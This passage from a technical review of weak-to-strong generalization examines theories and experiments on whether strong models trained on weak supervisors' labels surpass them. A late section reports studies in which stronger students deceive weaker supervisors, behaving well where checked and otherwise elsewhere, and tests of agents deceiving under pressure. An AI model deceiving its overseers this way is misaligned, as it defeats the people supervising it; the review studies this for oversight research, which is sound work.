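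The theory still gives a reason for caution about experiments that vary model size but keep the training recipe fixed. In the theoretical models, a penalty, a stopping time or a large enough number of weak labels could each reverse the ranking of two students, so a sweep over sizes finds the best gap for only one recipe. The 2023 chess experiments, for example, used the same recipe for students of every size. Their PGR may have fallen because the gap grew or because the recipe suited the larger students less well. Separating these explanations would require tuning the recipe for each pair of models.

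## How weak can the supervisor be if pretraining has taught the student the task?

In most of the analyses so far, the student learns the task only from the weak labels. But a large pretrained model may already know much of it. The labels might then only need to show which task the developer has in mind, and a very weak supervisor could perhaps do that.

### Easy skills from the supervisor, hard ones from pretraining

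Moniri and Hassani analyse a task that combines two skills. Their example is holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. Vocabulary and grammar are easy to learn but specific to that language. Logical reasoning is hard to learn but useful in many tasks, so a student with broad pretraining may already have it. In their model,

true answer = σ_e(x · β_e) + σ_h(x · β_h)

where x is the input, β_e and β_h are perpendicular directions for the easy and the hard skill, and σ_e and σ_h are fixed functions of the input's position along each direction. Learning a skill means finding its direction.

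The shape of the function determines how hard its direction is to find. A linear fit will detect the direction if the answer tends to rise or fall along it, but will miss the direction of a function like z² − 1, which has no overall trend. The information exponent, p, is the lowest degree of polynomial that correlates with the function when the inputs are Gaussian. It is 1 for a function with a linear trend, 2 for z² − 1 and 3 for z³ − 3z.

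In d dimensions, random weights have a correlation of only about 1/√d with the right direction. Early in training, the pull towards that direction is roughly proportional to the correlation raised to the power p − 1. With d = 10,000 and p = 3, a student with random weights starts with a correlation of about 0.01 and a relative pull of 0.0001. A student that starts with a correlation of 0.5 has a relative pull of 0.25, which is 2,500 times as strong.

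In Moniri and Hassani's analysis, the supervisor starts from random weights and takes one training step on correct labels, which aligns it with the direction for the easy skill but not the one for the hard skill. The student starts with the hard skill's direction in its weights, and one step on the supervisor's labels aligns it with both. So the supervisor has to get the easy skill partly right, but its labels need not contain any information about the hard one.

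In a made-up example of what this could mean for the gap, the easy part of the answer has a mean square of 0.2 and the hard part 0.8. A supervisor that has learned only the easy part has an error of 0.8, and a student that adds the hard part from pretraining has no error. If the supervisor gives the easy part at half its proper size, its error rises to 0.85 and the student's to 0.05. The gain is 0.8 in both cases, but in the second the student copies the supervisor's error on the easy part.

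The theorem does not guarantee results this good. It describes the directions in the network's first layer, but the analysis leaves out training the output weights that would turn those directions into predictions, so it does not give the student's error. A student that fitted the weak labels completely would also learn to ignore the hard part, because the labels contain none of it. Moniri and Hassani warn that too much training can make the student forget the hard direction, and their proof covers only one training step.

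### Learning the hard pattern from the labels

In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, the student starts from random weights and has to learn the hard patterns from the weakly labelled data. Each input contains two patterns and some noise. An easy pattern points in a fixed direction for each answer. A hard pattern can appear as either a given vector or its negative, so the two versions cancel in any weighted sum. The supervisor is linear, so it can only guess on inputs that have no easy pattern. The student is a small network whose units can respond separately to the vector and its negative.

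As in the overlap account by Shin and colleagues, the student learns the hard pattern from inputs that contain both easy and hard patterns, and the paper proves that ordinary training can achieve this. About half the labels on inputs with only the hard pattern are wrong, so the theorems require enough inputs with both patterns to outweigh those wrong labels.

The result depends on the number of weak labels. In the paper's simulation, 30% of inputs had only hard patterns, and the supervisor's overall accuracy was 85.1%, about what it would get by guessing on those inputs and labeling the rest correctly.

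| Weak labels | What the theory describes | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Few | The student memorises the noise and fits every label, but learns the hard pattern poorly | 75 labels: test accuracy stays near the supervisor's |
| More | The student still fits every label, including wrong ones, but predicts new inputs well | 2,000 labels: test accuracy exceeds the supervisor's |
| Many | The student learns both patterns before the noise, and early on it gives the true answer even for wrongly labelled training inputs | 20,000 labels: test accuracy is nearly perfect, then falls with further training |

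The boundary between the first two cases depends on

labels × (share of inputs with both patterns)² × (length of hard pattern)⁴ / (noise variance² × dimensions)

This quantity is about 0.5 for the run with 75 labels and 13.5 for the run with 2,000. Halving the share of inputs that contain both patterns quadruples the number of labels needed.

The paper does not prove the late decline in the third case, but it suggests that once the student fits the correct labels well, they barely affect its weights, so the wrong labels dominate further training. The simulations also fall outside the theorems' conditions. With these settings, the paper's "data-scarce" regime, which covers the first two rows, would have to end below about 114 labels.

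A test on altered images of handwritten digits gave a similar but much noisier pattern. The student was 1.4 points less accurate than its supervisor with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. The student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1 to 4 points across five runs, so the drop in its advantage from 1,000 to 2,500 labels may be due to chance.

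So the supervisor can be useless on a large part of the task, as long as it is nearly perfect on the rest. A supervisor that made as many mistakes, but on inputs with an easy pattern, would not meet the theorems' conditions.

### How accurate the labels must be

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) derives an explicit limit on the supervisor's error. The reward is a sum of several tasks, each depending on one direction. Pretraining has narrowed each direction down to a subspace of s dimensions, far fewer than the input's d, but has not taught the student the direction itself. The supervisor knows only the target task. The student generates inputs that lie almost entirely in the target's subspace, and trains on a transformed version of the supervisor's outputs.

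The theorem depends on the largest of three quantities: the error in the supervisor's outputs, the misalignment of its units with the true direction, and the share of generated inputs from outside the target's subspace. If the largest is at most about 1/√s, a constant share of the student's target-task units align with the true direction after roughly s^1.5 inputs. Their remaining misalignment can be as small as that largest quantity, ignoring logarithmic factors, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it gets any smaller.

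Stronger pretraining therefore makes a weaker supervisor acceptable. Ignoring constants, the limit is 0.01 when s is 10,000 and 0.1 when s is 100. The student starts with a correlation of about 1/√s with the true direction, while the supervisor's errors push the student's weights out of the subspace. The limit exists because the proof works only if this drift stays smaller than the correlation.

The theorem does not establish a gain on the target task, because the misalignment it guarantees for the student is never below the supervisor's own. Awano and Suzuki count the student as surpassing its supervisor because it learns the target while keeping its knowledge of the other tasks, which the supervisor never had. They prove that the student keeps the directions for those other tasks if the tasks have more units than the target, a smaller weight in the reward, or both.

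They simulated two tasks with d = 1,024, s = 128 and a correlation of 0.3 between the two directions. After 10,000 steps, target units that met the theorem's starting conditions reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the target direction, and the other task's units stayed at about 1 with their own. Standard fine-tuning on correct labels did worse. After 20 million steps, the target units had not converged, and the other task's units had drifted to an alignment of about 0.8 with the target direction.

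This does not show that weak labels are better than correct ones, because standard fine-tuning also used inputs from all 1,024 dimensions and left out the label transformation. In the theorem, a perfect supervisor could only improve the guarantee. Keeping the other directions may not be enough in practice. Awano and Suzuki point out that fitting the output weights to the weak labels by ridge regression would drive the other tasks' weights to zero, and they leave this problem open.

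### How strong pretraining must be

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how close to the answer the student has to start. In their model, the target, the supervisor and the student are all the same function of the input's projection onto a direction, but each has its own direction. The function has an information exponent of at least 3. Pretraining finds the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most, and the weak labels determine its sign. The student then trains on weak labels, one new example at a time.

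From a random start, the student makes no progress if the number of examples is only proportional to d, even with correct labels. From a start whose correlation with the truth exceeds a threshold τ, it stays in a region where correct labels would pull it towards the truth. The supervisor must also meet a condition:

φ ≤ μ × √((1 − τ) / 2)

Here φ limits how far the weak labels can change the average training update, and μ measures how strongly the correct labels pull. The bound on the student's squared distance from the truth then moves from 2 − 2τ towards

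2φ²/μ² + a term for the size of the training steps

Halving the supervisor's bias φ therefore cuts its contribution to a quarter. At the largest bias the condition allows, this contribution is 1 − τ, half the starting distance.

The bound can prove that the student is closer to the truth than the supervisor only if the supervisor's direction lies outside the region and still meets the condition on φ. If the supervisor's direction lies inside the region, the paper's inequality implies that that direction's distance from the truth is at most φ/μ, so the first term of the student's bound is at least twice the supervisor's squared distance.

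The guaranteed region is also very small. For three example functions, the student would have to start within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the true direction. In simulations, the region extended to about 50 degrees, or a correlation of about 0.64.

The simulated supervisor had a correlation of 0.5 with the truth. Students that started with a correlation of 0.1 never beat it, while those that started at 0.7 or 0.9 did. But these better students started at distances of 0.77 and 0.45 from the truth, compared with 1 for the supervisor, so they were ahead before they saw any weak labels. Their advantage came from pretraining, and long fine-tuning slowly moved them towards the supervisor's level.

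Yao and colleagues then tested real language models as students, using 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B saved during pretraining. Models such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B supervised them on judging which replies were more helpful or more harmless. Because the student's size stays fixed, only pretraining widens the gap. The earliest students did badly, and roughly the first 15 versions of Pythia showed no weak-to-strong generalization. Accuracy then improved and eventually levelled off with some fluctuation.

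These results support the importance of pretraining, but they do not test the proposed mechanism. Each student trained only a linear function on frozen features, which avoids the random-start trap. The early students more likely failed because their features were poor. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, the accuracy of a linear probe (a linear classifier on the model's internal features) accounted for about 90% of the variation in the weakly trained students' accuracy. This close link is unsurprising because the probe resembles the ceiling model. Yao and colleagues attribute the final plateau to errors in the weak labels, but a plateau in the ceiling model's accuracy would produce the same pattern.

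### When the labels identify the wrong task

If the student only has to choose among tasks it already knows, the supervisor can be very weak. Suppose a student can judge perfectly whether a film review is positive and whether it is long, and adopts whichever task better matches the weak labels. Suppose also that sentiment and length are unrelated. If the supervisor is right about sentiment 52% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to length, its labels match the length task 50% of the time. After about 5,000 labels, the difference is twice its standard error, so the student will usually choose sentiment and then make no mistakes. With a 70% accurate supervisor, about 50 labels would be enough.

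Now suppose the supervisor is right about sentiment 70% of the time, but its labels match length 75% of the time. The student adopts length and is right about sentiment only half the time, and more labels make this outcome more certain. In this example, the labels have to fit the intended task better than any other task the student might adopt, so the threshold is not a fixed level of accuracy. A student with broader pretraining may have learned more such alternatives, so widening the gap could make the intended task harder to identify.

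The theorems mostly leave this problem out. Awano and Suzuki's student is already given the subspace to search. In the model of Yao and colleagues, the student only has to choose between the true direction and its opposite, and any supervisor positively correlated with the truth can settle that with enough labels, though it may take a great many. For the function z³ − 3z and inputs that vary equally in all directions, a supervisor whose direction has a correlation of 0.5 with the true direction gives labels that have a correlation of 0.125 with the true labels. If the direction's correlation is 0.1, the labels' correlation is 0.001, and detecting it takes over 15,000 times as many labels.

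In the review example, the student's error no longer depends on the supervisor once the student has chosen the right task. The AIME runs by Uzunoğlu and colleagues somewhat resemble this, since very different supervisors produced similar students. But the guarantees in both 2026 papers get worse as the supervisor does, because their students have to learn a direction from the labels rather than just select a skill they already have. These guarantees are upper bounds on the student's error, so the actual error may depend less on the supervisor than the bounds do.

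### Tasks missing from pretraining

In Moniri and Hassani's model, a student that did not learn the hard skill in pretraining can learn only the easy one from the labels, because the supervisor lacks the hard skill too. In Awano and Suzuki's model, a student with no knowledge of the subspace would have to search all d dimensions. Extending their formula to this case would lower the limit on the supervisor's error from about 0.09 to 0.03 at the sizes they simulated. In Yao and colleagues' model, no supervisor would be good enough, because the student fails even with correct labels.

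These models therefore predict little or no gain on a hard task that pretraining did not cover. Burns and colleagues found low PGR on reward modelling and for wide gaps on chess, which is consistent with this prediction. The comparison is only suggestive, because their pretraining data did include chess games, and well-pretrained Pythia and OLMo students could beat their supervisors on reward modelling. First training the student on task-related text raised PGR on reward modelling. Awano and Suzuki suggest that this step concentrates the student on the target's subspace, though they note that it could also disturb what the student knows about other tasks.

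Pretraining is not always necessary. The students in *From Linear to Nonlinear* and in the random-feature networks of Medvedev and colleagues start from random weights and can still beat their supervisors. Yao and colleagues acknowledge such cases and claim that pretraining is necessary only in the case of large language models. Their result that a student starting from random weights gets stuck also depends on the task being a function with no linear or quadratic trend, so a student could still learn an easier task that was missing from pretraining.

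## Which assumptions fail for real language models?

A proof about a simplified student can still be useful if its simplifications change only the size of an effect. It is misleading if dropping an assumption reverses the effect, so that a capability gap that helps in theory hurts in practice.

| Assumption | Results that need it | Results that do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features, with training only on top | Misfit theorem, projection formula, most early-stopping and error-inheritance formulas | Coverage bounds, two-sided disagreement bound |
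| Realizability | Misfit theorem and its extension to cross-entropy | Projection formula, coverage bounds, averaged-supervisor bound |
| Convexity and exact minimisation | Misfit theorem | Coverage bounds, two-sided disagreement bound |
| Squared error on numerical targets | Projection formula, most early-stopping and error-inheritance formulas | Coverage bounds, Wu and Sahai's classification result |
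| Consistency across similar inputs | Coverage bounds | All the others |
| Training and test inputs drawn alike | All of them, in some form | None |

### Does fine-tuning leave the representation fixed?

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, so taken literally the assumption is false. The usual defence is that the changes are small. Write w₀ for the pretrained weights and Δ for the change that fine-tuning makes. Then

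output(w₀ + Δ) ≈ output(w₀) + Δ · gradient

The gradient measures how strongly the output for a given input responds to each weight. Its value at w₀ stays the same throughout training, so the fine-tuned model is approximately a linear function of the gradient's entries, one per weight, not of the last layer's activations. Researchers call this the kernel regime. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) rely on it to apply a linear theory to fine-tuning in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*

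The best evidence against it here comes from Burns and colleagues. When they fine-tuned the student on weak labels and then fitted a linear classifier to its last-layer activations with correct labels, it averaged 78% accuracy. Without that fine-tuning, the same kind of classifier had reached only 72%, against 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels, so training on flawed labels had closed 60% of the difference. If fine-tuning hardly moved the activations, the classifier should have scored about the same both times. (A classifier can amplify small changes, so this does not quite refute the approximation, but six points is a lot to explain that way.)

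The approximation also includes output(w₀), the student's prediction before it sees any weak labels. Most linear analyses leave this term out by starting the student at zero. But Burns and colleagues found that their largest models were competitive with fine-tuned ones on many tasks when given only five correctly labelled examples in the prompt.

The student's starting point affects its final error whenever training stops early. Suppose the true answer is 1, the supervisor's label is 0.5, and training moves the student halfway towards that label. A student that starts at 0 ends at 0.25, and its squared error falls from 1 to 0.56. A student that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.7, and its squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.09. Further training towards the label would keep lowering the first student's error and raising the second's.

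On the language tasks, the effect of the capability gap looked similar with frozen features and with full fine-tuning. Relaxing the assumption of frozen features therefore seems to change how much a student gains more than whether a wider gap helps, at least on those tasks.

### Can the student express the truth?

Exact realizability is implausible for any real task, but a low accuracy ceiling does not prove that it fails. When people disagree about which of two replies is better, the correct target is a probability, and even a model that computed it perfectly would mispredict many individual choices. A ceiling of 82% therefore reflects both the student's limits and ambiguity in the labels. The ten-point gap between the linear classifier and full fine-tuning is stronger evidence that realizability fails for frozen features, because ambiguity affects both equally.

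The failure of realizability matters most at narrow gaps. In Li and Cai's formula, the gain is the filtered error minus the lost truth. The filtered error cannot exceed the supervisor's whole error, so the gain is negative whenever the supervisor's error is smaller than the lost truth. The misfit theorem, by contrast, assumes that no truth is lost and guarantees a nonnegative gain at every gap. Dropping realizability therefore strengthens the case for a student with a better representation and weakens the case for a supervisor nearly as good as its student.

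### Convexity and exact minimisation

The functions that a network of fixed size can compute do not form a convex set, because computing the average of two networks generally requires a wider one. Charikar and colleagues' tests with nonlinear outputs suggest that this matters little. In the kernel regime, the functions do form a convex set, because averaging two small weight changes averages the model's raw scores.

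The assumption of exact minimisation is more troublesome in the kernel regime. A language model with billions of weights has billions of gradient features, but a typical experiment uses only a few thousand weak labels. Unless the gradients vary in only a few directions, as Liu and colleagues assume, such a student can fit almost anything. Given unlimited labels and enough training, it would copy its supervisor and perform no better.

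If a very flexible student minimised its loss exactly, the capability gap would make no difference. Real students gain partly because their training stops before they reach that minimum. Whether a larger gap helps or hurts them therefore depends on the training recipe as well as on the two models.

### From numbers to classes and text

Squared error and accuracy can give very different results for a very weak supervisor, as the earlier single-direction example showed. When the capability gap is wide, the same case can look hopeless by squared error and perfect by accuracy. Theories based on squared error therefore overstate the harm from a weak supervisor whenever only the sign of the answer matters.

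The theory fits generated text less well. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) notes that errors can occur in a single token (a word or piece of a word), in a span, or in the whole response. A single number for the supervisor's error does not distinguish a worked solution with one bad step out of ten from one that is wrong from the first line. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters, since their student improved with one weak supervisor's solutions and got worse with another's.

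Disagreement is also an unreliable sign of either faithful learning or improvement when it is measured on text that the student writes. The misfit theorem compares both models on a fixed set of inputs. In on-policy distillation, the student's own writing becomes the input, so the student can reduce the measured disagreement by changing what it writes. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) describes students that fell into loops, in one case repeating "I hope it is correct" 149 times in a mathematics problem. Once a phrase has appeared often enough, the supervisor also predicts that it will appear again. In a controlled test, sixteen repetitions reduced the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models by a factor of 63, with no improvement in reasoning.

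### Do students treat paraphrases alike?

The coverage bounds assume that the student rarely changes its answer when someone rewords the question, and how rarely depends on the supervisor. The version of the theorem that allows some inconsistency can count an input as robust if the student changes its answer on at most 10% of its paraphrases. If the supervisor mislabels 33% of a class, the expansion is 0.9, and the student corrects every wrong label, this version guarantees an improvement only when the student changes its answer on fewer than about 0.6% of random paraphrases. That is a demanding standard for a language model, but a student that misses it may still do well because the bound is a worst case.

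This assumption could determine whether a larger gap helps or hurts, because the coverage theory favours a larger student if it is more consistent and a smaller one if the larger is merely more flexible. The size sweeps compare students by accuracy and by agreement with the supervisor, neither of which shows whether larger students are more consistent. Burns and colleagues list consistency among the properties that a developer might be able to measure without correct labels, so the missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could paraphrase the test questions and count how many answers change at each model size.

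### When the data shift

The misfit theorem holds for any supervisor, including one trained on quite different data, but it assumes that the student's unlabelled inputs resemble its test inputs. Liu and colleagues vary both kinds of mismatch in a model of spurious correlation, where an irrelevant feature predicts the answer. For example, cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so photographs that break this pattern form a minority group.

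Let ℓ be the minority's share of the supervisor's labelled data, u its share of the student's unlabelled data, and t its share of the test data. Both models can express the truth, so all error comes from noise in the supervisor's training labels. With plentiful weak labels, and in multiples of a common noise factor, their formulas give

supervisor error = p + (t − ℓ)² × m

student error = 1 + (u − ℓ)² × m, if it shares none of the supervisor's group features

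student error = 2 + (t − ℓ)² × m, if it shares only the one that separates the groups

The parameter p is one more than the number of the supervisor's group features, and m measures how far apart the groups lie in the supervisor's representation, relative to the spread within each group. The table uses p = 5, m = 50 and a balanced test set (t = 0.5).

| Supervisor's data (ℓ) | Student's data (u) | Supervisor error | Student sharing one feature | Student sharing none |
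|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% minority | 50% minority | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 50% minority | 10% minority | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| 10% minority | 10% minority | 13 | 10 | 1 |
| 10% minority | 50% minority | 13 | 10 | 9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that less similar pairs gain more, and three of the rows support this. In the second row, however, a wider gap in representation turns a gain into a loss. That student cannot distinguish the groups, so it learns the label the supervisor gives a typical majority example and applies it to every example. Whenever the student's data match the test data, as in the first and last rows, both students beat the supervisor, as the misfit theorem requires.

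The second row may be unreliable because the formula counts only the spread within each group, while a supervisor trained on both groups also learns from the distance between them. Including that distance would shrink the penalty, perhaps enough to remove the reversal.

The experiments used five pretrained image models with frozen features and four datasets in which the minority made up at most 5% of the original training data. Making the student's data more balanced raised the gain when the supervisor had learned from balanced data, and reduced it when the supervisor had learned from the original, unbalanced data. The table shows the same pattern for the student that shares no features, whose gain is 12 in the third row and 4 in the last. The published curves average over model pairs, so they show the effect of the mismatch but not the effect of the gap. Retraining each student on the examples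 it was most confident about, with a loss more tolerant of wrong labels, raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) changed the data more drastically in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. They trained AlexNet on images from one source and used it to label images from another. They then trained a linear classifier on those labels, using frozen features from ViT-B/8, the stronger of the two image students described earlier. Each figure is the average of ten runs.

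| Dataset | What changes | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Reported PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Nothing | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% | 61% |
| iWildCam | Camera location | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% | 4% |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% | 2% |
| FMoW | Time | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% | −1% |

The models are the same in every row, but the accuracy gap between supervisor and ceiling grows from 20 points on ImageNet to 51 on iWildCam. The student's gain over its supervisor barely grew with it. These are different tasks, so distribution shift may not explain all of the difference. In a cleaner test on corrupted ImageNet pictures, the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 types of corruption.

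A plausible reason, based on the coverage account, is that a supervisor that has never seen a certain camera's pictures may mislabel nearly all of them, so the mislabelled pictures have few correctly labelled neighbours. The supervisor is also wrong more than half the time on iWildCam and FMoW, and the main coverage theorem doesn't apply to error rates that high.

A gap that widens because the supervisor is on unfamiliar ground is different from one that widens because the student is larger. Jeon and colleagues found little sign that larger students suffer. With GPT-2 as supervisor, average PGR rose from 11% for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student to 30% for a 7-billion-parameter one, and from 3% to 17% for Llama students of 1 and 8 billion. With the small image network SqueezeNet as supervisor, it was 14% for both a small and a large student. Weakening the supervisor did more harm. For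 the large image student, replacing ResNet18 with SqueezeNet cut PGR from 27% to 14%. (These averages mix shifted and unshifted tasks.)

A supervisor's size also predicts its accuracy less well when the data shift. Among AlexNet supervisors that differed only in their random seed, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.8 points on ImageNet and 6.6 points on iWildCam. Across the three shifted image datasets, choosing the best of three supervisors with hindsight raised the student's average accuracy from 46.8% to 51.7%. A method that learned during training how much to weight each supervisor reached 52.0% without hindsight.

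### Human errors and human answers

Burns and colleagues name two ways their experiments differ from the problem that motivates them, in which people supervise a model more capable than themselves. Both differences could make today's results look too good.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" uses the term "imitation saliency" for one difference between its experiments and human supervision of future models. The student models in the experiments had no particular reason to learn what mistakes a small language model makes, but a future model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people will say. It might then learn to answer as its human supervisor would, including the supervisor's mistakes.

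A simple argument implies that a student given enough weak labels will imitate its supervisor instead of learning the truth. The labels can be explained either as the truth with some errors or as whatever this supervisor would say. The imitation explanation fits every label. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time, the truth explanation needs about 0.72 extra bits per label to account for the errors, or 722 bits over 1,000 labels. A student that learns the most compact explanation will then imitate unless the supervisor's habits take at least that many more bits to describe than the truth. If the supervisor is right only 60% of the time, the truth explanation needs 0.97 extra bits per label, so imitation becomes the more compact explanation after fewer labels. A stronger student that already has a good model of people can describe the supervisor's habits in fewer bits. Widening the gap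 with either a weaker supervisor or a stronger student therefore seems to favour imitation.

Larger students in the 2023 sweep agreed less with their supervisors' errors. In terms of the argument, stronger pretraining made the truth easier to represent faster than it made a small model's quirks easier to represent. That is good evidence that size alone does not lead to imitation when labels are limited. But the supervisors' errors were unfamiliar to the students, and a human supervisor's errors would not be. When the same researchers put the supervisor's answer in the prompt, the students copied it and PGR nearly vanished. Shi, Cheng and colleagues also argue, in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, that strong students overfit to wrong labels because of their ability to fit labels.

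So the reply holds for the experiments but may not hold for human supervisors. If it doesn't, the predicted effect of the gap could reverse, because a stronger student would also be better at imitating its supervisor. Burns and colleagues suggest testing this directly by having young schoolchildren label data for today's best models and seeing whether the results resemble those with small-model supervisors.

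Their other concern is pretraining leakage. Simple science questions like those in their tests almost certainly appear in the pretraining text, along with human answers, so the weak labels may only have to bring out answers the student has already seen. The pretraining text would contain no such examples of superhuman knowledge, which might make that knowledge harder to elicit.

Leakage may therefore make the pretraining theories look more applicable than they will turn out to be, since they predict large gains from a wide gap only when pretraining covers the task. One result suggests that leaked answers are not essential. The image students in the AlexNet experiments outperformed their supervisor even though they had never seen a classification label during pretraining. But people recognise objects easily, so we can infer little from this result about knowledge that nobody has.

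### What if the student is not passive?

All these theories treat the student as a function that training selects for its low loss. None allows for a student that behaves well where its supervisor can check and differently elsewhere. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests for such behaviour and reports that it grows with the capability gap.

One study trained a strong model to prefer harmless replies using a weaker model's labels, then repeated the training with a conflicting objective. In one version, the loss rewarded the strong model for harmful predictions. In another, the strong model also learned from examples of helpful replies. The deception score covers the test cases that the strong model got right without the conflict and wrong with it. It is the share of these cases on which the weaker model was less than 75% confident in the right answer, but a copy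 of the strong model trained on correct labels was at least 75% confident.

With GPT-2 and OPT models, scores were mostly around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the smallest GPT-2 was the supervisor. Scores rose with stronger students and fell with stronger supervisors. The same pattern appeared when students, now including Mistral-7B, were trained only on which reply the supervisor preferred, without its probabilities. Training through an intermediate model lowered the score somewhat, but keeping only the supervisor's correct, confident labels did not.

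Part of the trend is automatic, because a stronger student knows more things that its supervisor doesn't. But Yang and colleagues found that the score rose faster than the share of test cases where only the student knows the answer. They infer that stronger models are more prone to deceive.

A passive student could also produce this result. If the supervisor gives the right answer a probability of 0.55, the student learns to be similarly unsure, and a small push from a conflicting objective can change its answer. With a label of 0.95, the answer is much harder to change. Damage would then be concentrated where the supervisor was unsure, even if the student did not represent what the supervisor knows. The confident copy of the strong model does not rule this out, because it learned from correct labels that the student never received. Filtering would not help either, since it removes labels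 from the region where the student needs them. To separate the two explanations, one could take cases on which the student was equally confident before the conflict and test whether it still fails more often where the supervisor is unsure.

Yang and colleagues also measured a version without conflict and found a similar rise, but they call its interpretation ambiguous because ordinary errors in the weak labels could cause it. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) addresses this question by counting cases in which the student is confidently wrong while the supervisor is uncertain, separately from a broader count that includes mistakes the supervisor also makes confidently. This helps distinguish new blind spots from inherited errors, but it doesn't show why the errors occur.

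Evidence from other settings is mixed on whether more capable models deceive more. *DecepEval* (2026), a test of AI agents, finds that stronger models generally deceived less under pressure in tool-use tasks but had a weak tendency to deceive more in coding tasks. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) reports that a wider capability gap can make deception easier to resist. Its method scores a model's answer by how much the answer helps a weaker model predict what others will say. When the gap is wider, the weaker model relies more on the answer, so an honest answer helps it more and a misleading one hurts it more, which increases the difference between their scores. This training signal differs from the weak labels that the theories assume, and a developer would have to adopt it deliberately.

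## Can the best gap be chosen before training?

A developer with one student and several possible supervisors would like to pick a supervisor before doing any training. Charikar and colleagues' selection rule can't be used then, because it needs trained students and correct labels. Xue and colleagues propose a score that needs neither.

### A score from the two representations

The score comes from their formula for the prediction gap, (1/n) × ‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖², which measures the truth that the student's principal features can express and the supervisor's cannot. A developer doesn't know the true labels y, so Xue and colleagues assume the worst labels of the same size:

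prediction gap ≤ (mean squared label) × ‖P_s (I − P_w)‖²

The norm on the right is the largest factor by which the operation P_s (I − P_w) can stretch any list of labels. The mean squared label is the same for every supervisor, so the norm alone determines the ranking, and lower is better. To compute it:

1. Run both pretrained models on the same n unlabelled inputs and record their features. If training will fit only a linear function, these are the last layer's outputs. If it will change the whole model, they are the activations of every layer, normalised and joined into one long list.
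2. Keep only the directions in which the features vary most, meaning those whose variance is at least a share α of the largest.
3. For each model, build an n × n table K of the inner products between the features of every two inputs.
4. Compute P = (K/n) × (K/n + βI)⁻¹ for each model. If K/n has strength κ along some pattern of labels, P keeps a share κ/(κ + β) of that pattern. The constant β stands for everything in training that limits how well a model fits, such as penalties and early stopping.
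5. Multiply P_s by I − P_w and take the norm. A score near 0 means that the supervisor can express nearly everything the student can.

The choice of β matters because, if it were zero, the score could not rank supervisors with fewer directions than the student. They would all score exactly 1, because the student could always express some pattern that the supervisor missed completely.

Because the score doesn't use labels, it ranks supervisors by the worst task the developer might have, which may not be the actual one. Suppose the student can fully express two directions. Supervisor A expresses all of the first and none of the second, while supervisor B expresses 80% of each. A scores 1 and B scores 0.2. Lower scores are better, so B ranks first. But if the task depends only on the first direction, A teaches it perfectly and B leaves a prediction gap of 0.04 times the mean squared label.

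### How well the score ranked supervisors

Xue and colleagues tested the score on eight datasets, fixing the student and varying the supervisor each time.

| Student | Supervisors | Datasets | What training changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small transformers of three widths, pretrained for 1 to 50 passes | ESOL, FreeSolv, Lipop | A linear function |
| NV-Embed-v2, which turns text into features | 22 other models of the same kind | Two sets of ethical judgements | A linear function |
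| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Science exams, product reviews, reading comprehension | The whole model |

In every set-up, they report a strong Spearman correlation (a comparison of two rankings) between the score and the student's error. For Qwen-7B they tried 98 combinations of α and β, and the weakest correlation was around 0.6 on the three datasets. If both quantities are roughly normally distributed, choosing by a score with a correlation of 0.6 would identify the better of two random supervisors about 71% of the time. That makes the score useful for shortlisting supervisors but a weak basis for the final choice.

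Xue and colleagues' main results for Qwen-7B should be better than that, because they tuned α and β separately for each dataset and reported the best combination. A developer without correct labels couldn't do this, since it requires knowing the students' true errors, so the worst case is the safer figure to plan with. In the experiments with NV-Embed-v2, some combinations gave lower correlations, and they claim a clear positive correlation only for most combinations. The score also did worse for Qwen-7B when they used last-layer outputs instead of activations from all layers.

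The score was a better guide than model size. In the molecule experiments, some supervisors of width 64 produced better students than others of width 128, probably because they had been pretrained for longer, and the score reflected this. Among the smaller language models, the number of activations predicted the student's error poorly, while the score still predicted it well. Comparing the score with the supervisor's own accuracy, which a developer often knows, would be a harder test.

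The score doesn't help choose the student. A student with no useful features has P_s = 0 and gets a perfect score of 0, because learning from weak labels makes it no worse than it would have been anyway. The score generally improves as the supervisor's features cover more, so it tends to favour a narrower gap. It has no term for the noise filtering that Dong and colleagues found in pairs with little overlap.

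### Do the two models make the same mistakes?

Another approach is to compare the models' answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* pairs four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the language tasks from the 2023 experiments. For each of the 180 combinations, it measures the similarity between the fine-tuned supervisor and the student before the student is trained on any weak labels.

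Its measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), corrects for the fact that two accurate models agree often simply because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. With k options and average probabilities a₁ and a₂ on the correct one, chance agreement is

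a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

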